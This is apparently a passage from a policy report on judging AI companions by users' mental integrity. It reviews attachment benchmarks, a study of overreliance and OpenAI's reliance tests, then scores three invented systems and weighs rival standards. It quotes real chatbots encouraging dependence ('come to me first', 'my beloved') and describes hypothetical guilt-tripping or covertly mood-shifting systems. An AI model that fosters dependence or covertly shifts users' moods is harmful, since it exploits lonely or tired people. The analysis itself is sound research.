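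*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 played one of four users, such as Ray, a recently widowed man of 58 who opens with small talk. Depending on the conversation, Ray gradually came to treat the chatbot as a person, grew fond of it, let it make his decisions, or did all three. In the control conversations he did none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to twelve exchanges with eight models that anyone could use for free in April 2026. Two AI judges scored every reply from 0 (maintains boundaries) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively reinforces the bond).

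Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.14 on the main judge's scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.26. GPT-5 and its smallest version scored about 0.4, two Gemini models and Grok 4.1 Fast about 0.8, and an older Grok model 0.99. These averages include the control conversations, so they understate how far some models went under pressure. When the user escalated in all three ways, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash had passed 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models were still below 0.5. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7".

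The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4 again, and it gave the best scores to other Claude models. That could reflect bias, but the second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically. The judges differed in how strict they were. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52% of replies, and GPT-5.2 to only 9%. In 10 of 24 comparisons, they disagreed about whether a particular kind of pressure had significantly raised a model's score.

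A regulator could therefore use these results to compare how much models encourage attachment, but not to set a pass mark. A limit of 0.5 would pass four of the eight models on Claude's scores, but GPT-5.2's scores averaged 1.2 even in the control conversations, where no attachment was forming. Singh and colleagues say human ratings are the necessary next step.

The benchmark was also designed for conversations in which the user pushes for closeness, rather than the companion, as the apps in the farewell study did. Its conversations are also short, at twelve exchanges. In a trial run of 36 exchanges, the older Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved".

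*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines users rather than models, drawing on 114 real conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. Its taxonomy separates 14 behaviours that may signal overreliance from 35 possible harms, because people can rely on a companion without being harmed. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed signs of overreliance. Harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

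The most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which are hardly alarming. The behaviours that would worry a regulator most were rare in the chats. Users said in five conversations that they didn't need to talk to other people, and only one message showed a compulsive return to the app. Both behaviours may still be common in life, since someone who can't stay away from an app has little reason to mention it in the chat.

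Some of the harms also overlap with the behaviours. "Dependency" is one of the most common harms and "emotional dependence" is one of the most common behaviours, so it is unsurprising that they occur together.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could detect the behaviours automatically. For 12 of the 14, at least one setup did well. But one in five test messages showed the behaviour in question, far more than in real conversations. If a detector caught 90% of the messages in which users let the AI judge their feelings for them, and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, about 92% of its alarms in the test would be right. In the donated conversations, where only 0.7% of messages showed this behaviour, about three quarters would be false. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a gentle question, but it does a good deal of harm if the company responds by cutting off a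 lonely person's AI companion.

These tools measure what chatbots say or what users say. A claim of mental interference is about how the chatbot affects the user, and a transcript seldom shows whether the chatbot changed the user or the user was already like that. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a project at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers hope to study this effect with simulated users, so that developers can test chatbots before release without exposing real people to risky experiments. But a simulated Ray has no friends to lose touch with, so researchers would still have to check the results against real people.

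### What companies require of their own models

OpenAI has both written rules and a test for emotional reliance. The rules are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2025 OpenAI made explicit that models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. With users it knows or believes to be under eighteen, it should also refuse romantic role-play and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

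OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that do not break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence. The conversations are close to a worst case because they are typically very long and OpenAI seeds them with bad replies from older models to see whether the new one continues in the same way. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on the version of the test for under-eighteens.

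OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. Neither this percentage nor worst-case tests can show how common such replies were before the update, so OpenAI also measures live conversations. Sharma and colleagues did a similar check on Anthropic's chatbot for a different problem, distorted beliefs.

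OpenAI writes the policy, chooses the conversations and builds the grader, so its score measures how well a model follows OpenAI's idea of unhealthy dependence. That idea is open to dispute. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company trains ChatGPT to notice when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support and to encourage contact with other people. This may be what a withdrawn student needs, but a housebound man who has already tried everyone he knows may find it insulting, and he could fairly say that his sources of comfort are his own business.

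The rules also cover attachment more fully than mood. A model that secretly made its users a little more cheerful, without making them dependent or replacing their friends, would not obviously break any of the rules.

### Six questions and three invented systems

The list below draws on both proposals and on the factors that make an infringement harder to justify. It is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it.

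- *Awareness*: can people notice the influence and know what it is for?
- *Reasons*: does it work by giving them reasons they can weigh?
- *Leaving*: can they stop without pressure or loss?
- *Size*: how much does it change over months?
- *Vulnerability*: does it exploit a weakness?
- *Justification*: does consent, or some good that a gentler method could not achieve, justify it?

The answers to the first five questions help evaluators decide whether there is an infringement and how serious it is. Whether the infringement is a violation depends on whether it is justified.

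A hypothetical *clingy companion* for adults replies with something like "I'll just wait here in the dark, then" whenever users say goodnight. The company kept the line because a test showed that it made the average visit four minutes longer.

A *supportive chatbot* talks warmly with lonely people, remembers the names of their friends and relatives, and sometimes suggests calling one of them. Its maker explains this when people sign up. The chatbot says goodbye when users do.

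A workplace assistant hands out tasks at an insurance company. It guesses from what employees type whether they are tired or annoyed, and softens its tone before giving them extra work. They feel calmer and accept more of the work. The staff handbook mentions "adaptive communication", and nobody can turn the feature off.

| Question | Clingy companion | Supportive chatbot | Workplace assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
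| Awareness | Users see the guilt but not the test behind it | Yes | Hardly any |
| Reasons | Few, as nobody is waiting in the dark | Mostly | Few |
| Leaving | Possible, but with guilt | Easy | Only by changing jobs |
| Size | About 24 hours a year for a nightly user | Perhaps large | Better moods, more work |
| Vulnerability | Exploits users' kindness | Responds to loneliness without exploiting it | Exploits tiredness |
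| Justification | Revenue, unless users chose the feature | Consent and likely benefit | Calmer staff, though an open method might achieve this too |

Most evaluators would probably object to the companion and the workplace assistant and accept the chatbot. They would still argue about all three.

One evaluator might say that four minutes a night is too little to count and that adults know the companion is play-acting. Another would want to see how much users vary around that average, because if most leave at once and a few stay for an hour, those few may have a serious complaint. The company could settle much of the argument by making the clingy replies opt-in.

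The supportive chatbot may change its users' lives more than the other two systems do, so an evaluator cannot condemn a system just because its effect is large. The chatbot's suggestions can also hurt. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she replied in despair that she could not afford one. Someone whose relatives are violent may have good reason not to call them. An evaluator should therefore tell the chatbot to stop suggesting calls and check that it does.

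The workplace assistant is the hardest case because a good manager also speaks gently to tired people, which we call tact. But employees can usually see what a manager is doing, and a manager does not read everything they type. Horiuchi's scheme would place the assistant in Tier 3 if employees would lose their jobs for refusing to use it. The ban on coercive inference would probably not apply to a passing mood, which is not a core attribute, but it probably would apply if the assistant inferred depression and used it to get people to accept more work. Evaluators could disagree about whether taking on extra work is a big enough choice to trigger the ban on automatic intervention, since changes of wording are normally exempt.

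Under the European Commission's interpretation, by contrast, the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work would cover the assistant if it listened to employees' voices but not if it only read their messages, even though the employees would have the same complaint in both cases. That interpretation does not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

The list gives no way to weigh one answer against another, so a company could claim that excellent disclosure makes up for exploiting a weakness. An evaluator could borrow Horiuchi's method and treat some combinations of answers as decisive. For example, a system that secretly exploited a known weakness might fail however small its average effect was. Even then, evaluators might agree about which system is worse but disagree about which ones to ban, as the two AI judges did. The list would be more reliable for choosing between two versions of a product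 than for approving or banning one.

### Rival standards

An evaluator could ignore mental integrity and ask simpler questions: whether the product makes people ill, whether it leaves them better or worse off, or whether the company has deceived them.

Clinical harm is an attractive test because doctors already have criteria for depression and psychosis, and few people would oppose a regulator acting to prevent either. The Centre for Future Generations objects that a diagnosis comes too late, after months or years in which someone may have become dependent on an AI system or stopped trusting their own judgment. That is a good reason not to rely on clinical harm alone, but a regulator with a small budget could reasonably start with the products that make people ill.

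*Measured well-being* is the strongest rival to mental integrity as a standard, since it tracks what most users care about and researchers can study it with randomised trials. It would also excuse an AI companion that broke some rule about influence but made people's lives better. The usual objection is that averages can hide serious harm. The Centre for Future Generations argues that if a study combines different people and different ways of using a product, a small and disputed average effect is "a mathematical inevitability", whether or not some users are seriously harmed.

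This claim is too strong. A product that harmed most of its users would show a noticeable average effect, and if small average effects never counted as evidence against harm, no study could clear a product. The sensible remedy, which the think tank also recommends, is to require companies to share data on individual users over time so that researchers can look for harm in particular groups.

Under a *consumer deception* standard, a company is at fault if it misleads customers about something that affects their choices. A companion that promises "one more thing" when it has nothing to add would count as deceptive. The case against the clingy companion is much weaker if the company admits on the sign-up page that the app will try to make people stay.

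Suppose a company secretly tunes its chatbot to make everyone slightly happier. Nobody becomes ill, and measured well-being goes up. The secrecy might violate a deception standard, but a vague sentence in the terms of service could be enough to satisfy it. Under a mental integrity standard, users can object that someone altered their moods without giving them a chance to refuse, which the other standards can miss.

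A company violates the standard if it secretly raises users' moods, even if this harms nobody. People who care only about well-being will see that as a defect. But users who cannot tell that a company is raising their mood also could not tell if the company began to lower it, perhaps just before offering them an upgrade, so they have a reason to want a say before that happens.

A test of mental integrity can also miss harm. Suppose an AI companion is honest, never flatters or pleads, and says goodbye as soon as the user wants to leave. A woman enjoys its company so much that she starts skipping choir practice and loses touch with the other singers. She knew what she was doing and could have stopped at any time. Her life has changed a lot, but it is hard to say that anyone interfered with her mind. If she became lonelier, as people did in the French experiment, a measure of well-being would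 detect that.

The Centre for Future Generations could still say that she has lost cognitive integrity. It lists five needs that people increasingly meet through AI: to comprehend the world, connect, create, communicate and cope. It argues that the capacities behind these needs weaken if a system takes over the work. On this view, a companion could wrong her only by being easier than other people. But television and novels are also easier than other people, and a standard that covered them would leave her little freedom to choose how to spend an evening. A city worried about her could make the choir cheaper or easier to get to without proving that the company had done anything wrong.
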